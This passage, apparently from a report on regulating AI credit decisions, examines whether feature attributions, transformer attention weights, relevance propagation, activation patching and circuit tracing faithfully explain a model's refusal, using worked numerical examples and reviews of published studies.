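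The paper checked that its ranking of methods survives moderate changes in how much each legal requirement counts, but this does not test the points given to each method. SHAP's score for Article 86 is 0.80, the average of 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for sparsity. SHAP gets 1.00 for faithfulness because it is given 5 out of 5 both for naming only features that matter and for missing none. If it got 3 out of 5 for each, its Article 86 score would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors. The paper reserves the top marks for exact Shapley values, so a lender that uses an approximation would have to show by testing that the approximation deserves them.

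### What the weights cannot predict

Testing also requires running the model because, in general, nobody can work out from the weights how the score would respond to a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proves this under three main conditions:

- The method is "complete" and "linear". Complete means that the weights add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average reference score. Linear means that if the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's weight depends only on its own effect. SHAP meets both requirements.
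- Some people in the reference group have values of the feature outside the range of changes that the analyst is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration near the applicant, and differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, while linear models do not.

Suppose a model uses only income. It gives the applicant 180 points and the reference group an average of 200, so income has a weight of −20. An extra €1,000 would add 5 points to this applicant's score in one version of the model and subtract 5 in another. Both versions can have an average of 200 points, because the developer can adjust the scores of people with much higher or lower incomes to make up the difference. The weight is then −20 in both versions, so a regulator can't tell from it which one refused the applicant.

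The theorem covers every rule that someone might use to infer the model's behaviour from the weights. Let r be the chance that the rule recognises a model in which more income raises the score, and s the chance that it recognises one in which more income lowers it. Each chance refers to the hardest model of its kind. The theorem states that

r + s ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the weights alone can guarantee a better result than guessing.

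This result describes the worst case, and a lender could reply that it doesn't apply to its own model. The paper therefore also reports experiments with neural networks trained on real data, including a set of credit applications. The researchers changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the explanations had predicted the effect. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and other simple local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data like this, though not reliably. The researchers suspect this is because the networks trained on such data were often quite simple.

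The theorem does not rule out using weights to show what counted relative to a reference. It also does not strictly cover boosted trees, whose scores change in steps rather than gradually. But the income example works just as well with steps, so a lender using boosted trees should not expect to avoid the problem unless it has forced the score to move in only one direction as each feature increases.

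Someone with a specific question can usually answer it by running the model. "Would this applicant have passed with five more years of credit history?" takes one run. If the question is whether any change within a certain range would make a difference, the paper gives a formula for the number of runs. For one feature, the chance of detecting an effect with n randomly chosen values is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

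- ε is the smallest change in the output that the analyst wants to detect.
- δ is how far the analyst varies the feature.
- L is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the feature changes.

The formula works because an output that cannot change suddenly must differ over a range of values, and a random value has a fair chance of falling within that range. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, a single run has a 60 percent chance of missing the effect, and five runs have about a 92 percent chance of detecting it. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features change together. For ten features, the paper's estimate is roughly 20,000 runs to detect the effect more than 90 percent of the time. A computer can complete these runs quickly with most credit models, but the regulator needs access to the model or has to watch the lender run it.

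### Using an interpretable model from the start

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that important decisions should use models people can read directly, such as short lists of rules, so that post-hoc explanations are not needed. Her main reason is that an explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a simple model matches the complex one in 90 percent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and people cannot tell whether the one they received is correct.

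This is a strong argument against explanations that imitate the model, as LIME's do. It is weaker against Shapley values, which do not try to reproduce the model's outputs and, when exact, correctly answer a narrow question. Rudin also objects that explanations can leave out too much to be useful. That objection does apply to Shapley values, which can be identical for a model that refuses only people with both of two faults and a model that refuses anyone with either fault.

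She adds that complicated models make errors in the data more likely. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake. Lenders get much of their data automatically, so typing errors may be rarer, but a wrong entry is still much easier to find on a twelve-item scorecard than in a model with a thousand variables.

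Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful features, as in most credit files. Her claim addresses the main argument against such models, that they may predict default less accurately. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on the same data. Interpretable results helped the team find problems in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. She also reports that a model with three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, was as accurate as COMPAS.

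This evidence comes largely from her own research, and results for electricity grids and reoffending may not carry over to credit. The CFPB's examinations of credit card lenders offer a little more support. For most of the models they reviewed, examiners found alternatives that appeared to reduce racial disparities while predicting about as well. These alternatives used the same kind of algorithm, so they do not show that a scorecard would have predicted as well. They suggest, however, that a lender's claim to need its particular model is worth checking.

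Even a small loss of accuracy could be expensive. If the default rate among 100,000 borrowers rose from 4.0 to 4.2 percent, the lender would have 200 more defaults. A regulator can ask the lender to measure the difference by training a scorecard and boosted trees on the same records, approving the same number of people with each, and comparing how many defaulted. The result will be approximate, because nobody knows whether the people the lender refused in the past would have repaid.

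## What attention does inside a language model

A lender that uses a large language model has no fixed list of features to weight, but an analyst could shade each word of the application according to its attention weight. If "missed payment" were shaded dark, a regulator might well conclude that the missed payment caused the refusal. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on what the weights do in the model's calculation.

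### From the application to the decision

Most current language models are versions of the Transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) for machine translation. A model of this kind gets from the text of an application to a decision in four steps:

1. It splits the text into tokens.
2. It replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers that it learned in training. In the original Transformer, each vector had 512 numbers.
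3. It passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer calculates a change to the vector at every position and adds it to what is already there. This gives a running representation of the text, with one vector per position.
4. It uses the final vector at the last position to score every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token, such as "approve" or "decline".

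Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works within one position at a time (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). In "missed payment", for example, attention could copy information about "missed" to the position of "payment". The feed-forward part could then combine the two words into information about late repayment.

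The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel and learn to copy different information. The original Transformer had eight heads in each layer.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices, which are tables of numbers from training. This gives every position three new, shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, and the values are what the head copies. For all positions at once, the calculation is

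softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

- Q is a table with one query per row, and K and V are the same kind of table for keys and values.
- Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. QKᵀ therefore contains the dot product of every query with every key. To calculate a dot product, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. For example, (2, 1) and (3, 4) give 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10.
- d is the number of entries in each query and key, which was 64 in the original Transformer.
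- Softmax turns the scores for one position into weights. It replaces each score s with eˢ, where e is about 2.718, and divides by the total. The weights are therefore never negative and always add up to 1.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with 64 entries the product is typically around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores hinder training, because softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one position and hardly responds to small adjustments.

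A model that writes text also sets each position's attention scores for later positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero. In "missed payment, reported in error", the vector at "missed" therefore cannot contain information about the error.

### A comma and a missed payment

Suppose a head at the last position of the application reads from only two tokens, a comma and the word "missed" in "missed payment". To keep the example short, the value vectors have two entries instead of 64.

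| Step | Comma | "missed" |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of query and key | 17.6 | 0 |
| Score, after dividing by √64 = 8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| eˢ | 9.03 | 1 |
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value vector | (0.08, −0.06) | (3, 4) |
| Length of value vector | 0.1 | 5 |
| Contribution (weight × value vector) | (0.072, −0.054) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Length of contribution | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Adding the two contributions gives (0.372, 0.346). The model multiplies this sum by another matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the running representation at the last position.

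The comma has nine times the weight of "missed", but "missed" contributes more than five times as much. A display of attention weights would shade the comma and leave "missed" almost white. "Missed" contributes more than the comma whenever its value vector is more than nine times as long as the comma's.

### Weight times length

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of each contribution instead of the weight alone. They call this norm-based analysis, because "norm" is the mathematical term for length. They measure the length after applying the output matrix, which can stretch or shrink a value vector.

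"Attention Is Not Only a Weight" measures a token's contribution to an attention head's output by multiplying its attention weight by the length of the vector the head computes from it. The paper tested this measure on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words and has 144 attention heads. BERT's input includes a marker at the beginning of the text and a separator after each passage. These markers, along with commas and full stops, received high attention weights but generally contributed little. Separators that received more weight tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and close to zero for other tokens.

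Attention weights are therefore least reliable for markers and punctuation, but ranking ordinary words by weight can also give the wrong order of contribution. Vector lengths in BERT typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average for the head. A word with a weight of 0.30 and a length of 0.78 contributes 0.23, less than the 0.31 from a word with a weight of 0.25 and a length of 1.22.

Kobayashi and colleagues also ran a test with known answers, using attention in a German–English translation model to match German words with their English counterparts. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with weights and 25.0 percent with contributions. The improvement is modest, since the error rate with weights varied by several points between training runs.

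Length is also an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. If "missed" contributes (0.3, 0.4) and "repaid" contributes (−0.3, −0.4), each contribution has a length of 0.5, but together they add nothing to the representation.

### Why heads put weight on uninformative tokens

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that layers 6 to 10 of BERT put more than half of their attention on the separators, compared with about 1/64 if attention were split evenly. One head that linked objects to their verbs mostly attended to a separator when the current word was not a noun. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head does this when its function doesn't apply to the current word, and the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues later measured support this explanation.

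Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head cannot give every position a weight of zero even if nothing in the text is relevant. A token that can take the unneeded weight is therefore useful. In their survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a token an attention sink if it receives far more attention than its information would justify.

In models that write text, the main sink is usually the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that 99 percent of heads in LLaMA3-8B, an open model from 2024, gave the first token an average weight above 0.3 on texts of 64 tokens. The share tends to fall as texts get longer. When they replaced the text with random tokens, the share was still 91 percent, so the content can hardly be the reason. They also trained models with up to a billion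 parameters in which the weights did not have to add up to 1, and no sinks appeared. This is good evidence that softmax is at least partly responsible.

The first token is often a marker for the beginning of the text. The marker's vectors cannot depend on later tokens, so they are identical for every applicant. A head therefore gets no information about this applicant from the marker, no matter how much weight it places there.

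The weight still limits how much the head copies from elsewhere. Without the comma in the worked example, "missed" would have a weight of 1 and its contribution would rise from 0.5 to 5. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because this limit keeps a model from mixing too much information between positions. A model that learned to rely on the beginning marker can become much worse without it, as *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, although many of the heads that attend to the marker seem to do little.

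The 50-fold difference in length between "missed" and the comma is larger than usual. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compares value vectors in five open models. The first token's vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary token's in the same head. If the first token has a weight of 0.9 and an ordinary token has a weight of 0.1, the ordinary token contributes more when the ratio of lengths is 0.05 (0.1 against 0.045), but less when it is 0.30 (0.1 against 0.27). An analyst therefore has to check the value vectors, but the calculation does not show that the token with less weight usually contributes more.

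A short value vector may also matter. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle other media as well as text, found that the sinks' value vectors were short but still had structure. Adding information to the sinks improved the models' performance.

Leaving the sink out of the display can exaggerate how much attention a head gives to the remaining words. Suppose a head gives 0.80 to the beginning marker, 0.10 to "missed", 0.05 to "payment" and 0.05 to everything else. If an analyst hides the marker and rescales the rest, "missed" goes from 0.10 to 0.50, and a head that copied very little from the application now seems to focus on the missed payment. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports that many studies exclude special tokens and cautions that conclusions from the remaining words may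 not be justified if attention to the excluded tokens affects the model's output.

### What an attention weight leaves out

An attention weight is the share of a head's total weight that goes to a given position. It does not show what information the head takes from that position, which depends on the value vector. It also does not measure the position's share of the decision, because the head's output is added to a running representation that may be much larger, and other heads and the feed-forward layers add to it too.

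The weight also doesn't show what later layers did with the information. The weight in the earlier head would be the same whether a later layer used "missed" to raise the probability of "decline", used it to help produce a grammatical sentence, or hardly used it at all.

The weights also don't show why the head read from that position. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2.2 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 0 and −2.2. A weight of 0.9 on "missed" could mean that the word matched the query well, or that everything else matched badly. The scores depend on queries and keys, which are computed from the output of earlier layers. Gu and colleagues found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has an unusually short key, which would normally lower its score, but it still scores high because its key points in a similar direction to most queries. Kamath and colleagues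 needed a separate method to trace attention patterns back to the information that produced them.

### Positions that contain other words

In the first layer, the vector at "payment" represents little more than the word itself. After that layer, it may also contain information from other words, and attention heads in later layers copy this combined information.

Suppose an application includes the sentence "The applicant has never missed a payment." By the middle of the model, the vector at "payment" may contain information from "never" and "missed", so a head that reads from "payment" could pick up that the applicant always paid on time. A display of the head's attention weights would still shade "payment", as it might for an applicant who had missed several payments.

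Information can also reach the last position from a word to which that position gives no weight. Suppose "payment" gives "never" a weight of 0.6 in layer 1, and the last position gives "payment" a weight of 0.7 and "never" a weight of 0 in layer 2. Some information from "never" still reaches the last position through "payment". An analyst could multiply the two weights to get 0.42, but this figure ignores the lengths of the value vectors, the information already at "payment" and the effect of the feed-forward part.

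The position of a comma can also come to carry information in this way. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, inserted commas at clause boundaries and checked how well small language models predicted a later word. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the commas moved the right word up the model's ranking by about 3,300 places in one setting, compared with 280 for random words. Increasing the attention on existing punctuation and function words did not consistently help. They conclude that such tokens help through the information their positions accumulate, rather than through the attention they receive. The evidence is preliminary because they ran few repetitions and inserted the random words in random places, so the placement of the commas may explain part of the difference.

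### Eighty-four million weights

LLaMA-3.2-3B is a fairly small model, with 28 layers of 24 heads each, or 672 heads. If the application and instructions come to 500 tokens, each head calculates 500 × 501 / 2 = 125,250 weights, because the first position reads from one position, the second from two, and so on up to the last, which reads from 500.

| Calculation | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Scorecard with four features | 4 |
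| Language model reading 500 tokens | 84,168,000 |
| The same model after writing 200 tokens of reasoning | 164,875,200 |

An analyst who looks only at the last position, where the model produces its decision, still has 336,000 weights to examine. Averaging them over all heads leaves 500, one for each token, but can hide the head that matters. If one head gives "missed" a weight of 0.6 and the other 671 give it none, the average is less than 0.001. The first token would probably have by far the highest average, since so many heads use it as a sink.

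The analyst could instead follow the routes by which information travels. In a two-step route, one head copies information to an intermediate position and another head in a later layer copies it onwards. With 28 layers, there are 378 pairs of layers and 217,728 pairs of heads that could do this. Since there are nearly 500 possible intermediate positions, there are more than 100 million two-step routes from the first token to the last, and longer routes are even more numerous.

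The scorecard's four feature weights add up to the 80-point difference between the applicant's score and the average for all applicants. Each head's attention weights total 500 for any 500-token text, whether the model approves or declines the application.

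## Testing whether attention explains an output

A display of attention weights suggests that the model would have answered differently if it had attended to other words. Researchers began testing this in 2019 by changing the weights inside trained models and checking whether the output changed.

### Moving the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained small networks to predict, for example, whether a film review was positive or whether a hospital record indicated diabetes. Most were BiLSTMs, which process a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the network bases its prediction on that average.

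If attention weights explain a prediction, they should broadly agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input, and with the effect of deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the tasks with two possible answers, the average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. A value of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70 percent of pairs and disagree on 30 percent. Gradients and deletion generally agreed much better with each other.

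If attention explains a prediction, different attention weights should also produce a different prediction. Jain and Wallace first shuffled the weights at random, 100 times for each text. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In both experiments, the prediction often hardly changed. For one negative film review, the network had put a lot of weight on "waste". With most of the weight on "was" instead, it made practically the same prediction.

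Researchers suspect that changing a model's attention weights can have little effect on its prediction because the vector for each word already contains information about the other words. Suppose a text has two positions, and the vector at each summarises most of the review. One vector alone would give a 0.95 probability that the review is negative, and the other would give 0.93. If the prediction is simply their weighted average, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.948. Swapping the weights gives 0.932, a small change because both vectors contain nearly the same information. In simpler networks, where each vector represented only its own word, agreement between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the same tasks.

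The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights often changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words were very strong evidence. Shuffling might have a similar effect on a refusal that depends on a single word such as "bankruptcy".

### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They tested only whether the weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer, regardless of which words the information in those vectors came from. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 again, and ran the rest of the network. Then they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

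Removing the highest attention weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, and most exceptions were near ties. But removing it rarely changed the decision. In the networks the paper discusses in most detail, the decision stayed the same in more than 85 percent of cases on each of four datasets. Repetition probably explains some of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. The paper still describes the result as surprising, because these networks typically attended to ten or fewer sentences.

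Serrano and Smith therefore removed attention weights one after another, starting with the highest, until the decision changed. In ten of the 16 networks that mixed information between words, removing the weights in order of gradient took fewer steps for over half the test texts. They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance and that nobody should treat it as the justification for a decision.

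### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention agreed poorly with the other measures, but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately, without checking whether any trained network would produce them. The average film review had 179 tokens, so they could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one output constant, and it was unsurprising that they found alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one.

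"Attention is not not Explanation" reports four tests on BiLSTMs, neural networks that read text in both directions. The first test gave every word the same attention weight. On two tasks that sorted news texts by topic, this lowered F1, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by less than 0.01. The networks hardly needed attention for these tasks, so they are of little use for testing whether attention explains an output. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

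They then trained eight copies of a network with different random seeds. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights differed considerably between copies, although nobody had tried to make them differ. Finding alternative weights for these patients is therefore less impressive than it looks.

For the third test, they trained a rival network to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. The rival had to use the same parameters for all texts. It still matched the original's predictions with clearly different weights, although the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found.

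Finally, they passed the weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. If attention picks out useful words, its weights should help this network too. The table gives the resulting F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simpler network's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
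| The original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The rival | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights did better than equal weights on all four tasks, and much better than the rival's weights on three. This is good evidence that trained attention weights contain information about which words are useful for a task. It is weaker evidence about which words led to a single prediction, because a word can be useful across thousands of texts without having determined the prediction for a particular text.

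Two networks can make almost the same decisions with different attention weights, which supports part of Jain and Wallace's case. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful explanation. The problem may be smaller for other kinds of task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train networks with different weights for answering questions and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and did not succeed. But a credit refusal is a classification, and such networks have been trained for classification tasks.

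Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention explains an output depends on what "explanation" means. If an explanation only has to be plausible, other explanations do not count against it. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model. A regulator needs a faithful explanation under both EU and US law.

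All three studies from 2019 used small classifiers with one or two layers of attention. Their results do not automatically apply to a language model with hundreds of attention heads, where information can bypass any one head.

### Increasing attention in language models

In 2026, Dangal and Shakya extended the debate to models that generate text, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help carry information along a sentence. If these tokens do so by attracting attention, giving them more should improve the model's use of context. To test this, they added a fixed amount, at most 2, to the attention score of every such token, in every head and layer.

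They checked that attention had moved. With the largest increase, the average weight on these tokens at a distance of five tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B (16 percent) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B (24 percent). These percentages are relative to the original weights, not shares of all attention.

| Model | Effect of the extra attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
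| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | Better by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40 to 90, and about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse by up to 5 percentage points, but with only two random seeds |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than driving it. The experiment is a good idea, but the evidence is weak. They do not clearly define the outcome that got better or worse, and they confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens. The shift, a rise of 16 to 24 percent, was also strangely small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without the bonus, so tokens that had 30 percent of a head's attention should end up with about 76 percent.

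Another experiment gave the models four facts about people with invented names and tested whether they ranked the right name above the other three. When the relevant fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0 percent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 percent. Attention fades faster with distance in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so its lower score is what fading attention would predict, though Dangal and Shakya say the result runs opposite to that prediction. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for either view.

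Even a clear result would have concerned averages over all heads, not one head's attention to "missed" in one application.

### Tracing relevance back from the output

Other methods use more of the model's calculation than a single head's weights. Attention rollout combines the weights from all layers. It averages the heads' weights in each layer, counts the attention as half of the new vector and the existing representation as the other half, and multiplies the results from layer to layer. In the example where information from "never" reaches the last position through "payment", rollout halves the weights of 0.6 and 0.7, so the route counts for 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105.

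Rollout covers indirect routes but leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. It also does not depend on which output the analyst wants to explain, so it would give the same reasons for "approve" and "decline".

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output instead. The analyst divides the model's score for "decline" among the parts of the last layer that produced it, then divides each part's share among its own inputs, and so on back to the words. Suppose the score is 2.0, of which 1.5 comes from the vector at "payment" and 0.5 from the vector at "income". One layer earlier, "missed" may account for 1.2 of the 1.5 and "payment" itself for 0.3. The shares at each layer still add up to 2.0, which *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) calls a conservation law.

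LRP was not designed for Transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that LRP needs new rules for two of their operations: multiplying attention weights by value vectors, and normalisation, which rescales the vectors. If a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 are multiplied to give a contribution of 0.5, both were necessary, so there is no obvious way to divide the relevance between them. One rule treats the attention weight as fixed and gives all the relevance to the value. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the relevance between the two, so some also reaches the queries and keys used to compute the attention weight.

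*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested LRP and rollout on models of gene activity in individual cells, and LRP did far better. It masked the genes that each method ranked as important to measure how faithful the rankings were. In three comparisons, the LRP variant AttnLRP scored 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140, and rollout scored 0.017, −0.002 and 0.885. Some of these models were built on ordinary language models, but a cell's genes are a very different input from a credit application, so the result is stronger evidence against rollout than it is for using LRP in lending.

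Like feature weights, relevance scores may not predict the effect of changing an input. If an application mentions a missed payment twice and either mention is enough for a refusal, LRP might assign half the relevance to each mention, yet deleting one would not change the decision. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) deals with such differences between relevance scores and the effect of removing inputs one at a time.

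### Swapping activations between two applications

Activation patching directly tests how an internal component affects the model's output. The analyst runs the model on two texts that differ in one respect, then copies a component's activation (the set of numbers it produces for a particular text) from one run into the other.

Suppose two applications are identical except that one says "missed" and the other says "made". To measure the decision, the analyst subtracts the model's score for "approve" from its score for "decline". The result is 3 for the "missed" application and −1 for the "made" application, a difference of 4. The analyst then runs the "made" application again, but replaces one attention head's activation with the one from the "missed" run. If the result rises from −1 to 2, replacing that activation restores 3 of the 4 points, or 75 percent.

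This is much stronger evidence than an attention weight, because the analyst has changed the component and seen the decision change. But the test explains only why the model treated these two applications differently. If both applications mention a low income, swapping components between them will not show that income also affected the decision. The percentages do not have to add up to 100, since two heads that do the same job might each restore 75 percent.

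A component can be active and still have no measurable effect on the output. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this for AI agents, which reach a decision in several steps. In the paper's example, one step determines half of the outcome directly and the other half through a later step. The later step normally copies the earlier one, but does the opposite in about one run in ten. In those runs, changing the earlier step raises one half of the outcome and lowers the other by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. Similarly, an attention head could push directly towards "decline" while causing a later layer to push equally hard towards "approve".

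### Circuit tracing and the reasons for attention

Swapping one component at a time shows which components matter, but not what information they handle. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method called circuit tracing that addresses this. It replaces the model's feed-forward layers with an approximation built from many units, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as late payment. For one text and one output, the software then draws a graph showing which units were active and how strongly each affected the others and the output.

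For a credit refusal, the graph might run from "missed" to a unit for late payment and then to "decline". This is much closer to a reason than a display of 84 million weights. But it explains an approximation of the model, so the analyst has to check it by changing the units in the original model.

Circuit tracing also holds the attention weights at the values they had for this text and traces the information that passes through. The graph can therefore show that a head carried information from "missed" to the last position, but not why the head read from "missed". If the model refuses one applicant because a head read from the missed payment, and approves another because the same head read from the beginning marker, the graph leaves out the most important step, which is how the model determined where the head would read from.

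Kamath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, addressed this later in 2025. Their method relies on an attention score being the dot product of a query and a key. If each of these vectors is a sum of contributions from several units, the score is the sum of the dot products of each query contribution with each key contribution. Suppose the query at the last position is (2, 1), the sum of (2, 0) from a unit for "a decision comes next" and (0, 1) from a unit for "credit application". The key at "missed" is (3, −1), the sum of (3, 0) from "late payment" and (0, −1) from "past tense".

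| | Late payment (3, 0) | Past tense (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| A decision comes next (2, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| Credit application (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The four entries add up to 5, the dot product of the full query and key. The head gave "missed" a high score mainly because a decision was due and the word carried information about late payment.

This fills much of the gap but gives the analyst more to read. With 50 active units at each of two positions, a single attention score in one head involves 2,500 pairs of units.

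### Whether two analysts find the same circuit

A regulator who receives a circuit as evidence would want to know whether a second analyst would have found the same one. *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint by Mahale from August 2026, reports that a claim based on a circuit changed in 73.2 percent of pairs of defensible analyses. Mahale cites the figure again in his companion paper on AI agents, from September 2026.

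The study used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and one standard task. After a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mahale searched for the circuit behind this behaviour many times, varying seven choices an analyst must make, including how to switch a component off, how to measure the effect and how large a circuit to accept. He took every option from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the AI Act. The statement specified whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involved.

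Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's criteria. The most common statement, produced by 41.1 percent of these analyses, was that the behaviour is in early layers and spread over many components. The next, at 28.5 percent, was that it is in late layers and in few components. Two randomly chosen analyses therefore produce the same statement with a probability of about 0.27 (0.41² + 0.28², plus a little for the seven rarer statements) and disagree about 73 percent of the time.

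Part of this disagreement is about size. Two analysts may agree on where the behaviour arises even if one accepts 10 connections and the other accepts 10,000. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell, but 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed about which part of the model was responsible. The figure for randomly drawn circuits was 38.2 percent, so the search did find something.

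Agreeing in advance on the most influential choice, how to measure a circuit's effect, would help only a little. Fixing it reduced the disagreement from 73.2 to 59.4 percent. Mahale also tried a simpler statement for the person affected by a decision, with only two possible versions. The versions still differed in 39.5 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent if each were chosen by coin toss.

Mahale fixed his thresholds before running the main experiment, which makes it less likely that he chose them to get a striking result. However, his criteria for accepting a circuit kept almost every one he had measured by comprehensiveness but only 22 percent of those measured by sufficiency, so the design partly determined the mix of surviving analyses. He had planned a replication on a second model but not yet run it. The study did not test Anthropic's circuit tracing, and it is unknown whether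 the result holds for larger models or for credit decisions. Even so, the result gives a regulator good reason to ask which choices the analyst made and whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

Agreement alone would not be enough either, because evidence can be perfectly stable and still track the wrong thing, as Mahale points out in the paper on agents.

### Language models built to be interpretable

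Another approach is to train the model so that its explanations are part of how it calculates its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters trained this way at the company Guide Labs. The researchers used software to label the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, then added a layer just before the output in which each concept has its own direction. The score for every possible next token is the exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder for what the concepts do not cover.

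Suppose such a model refuses a credit application, and its score for "decline" exceeds its score for "approve" by 1.3.

| Part of the model's final layer | Contribution to "decline" minus "approve" |
|---|---|
| Late payment | +1.6 |
| Steady income | −0.7 |
| Remainder | +0.4 |
| Total | +1.3 |

If the analyst removes the contribution of the late-payment concept, the total must fall to −0.3 and the model will favour "approve". The explanation predicts this effect exactly, which neither an attention weight nor an LRP score is guaranteed to do.

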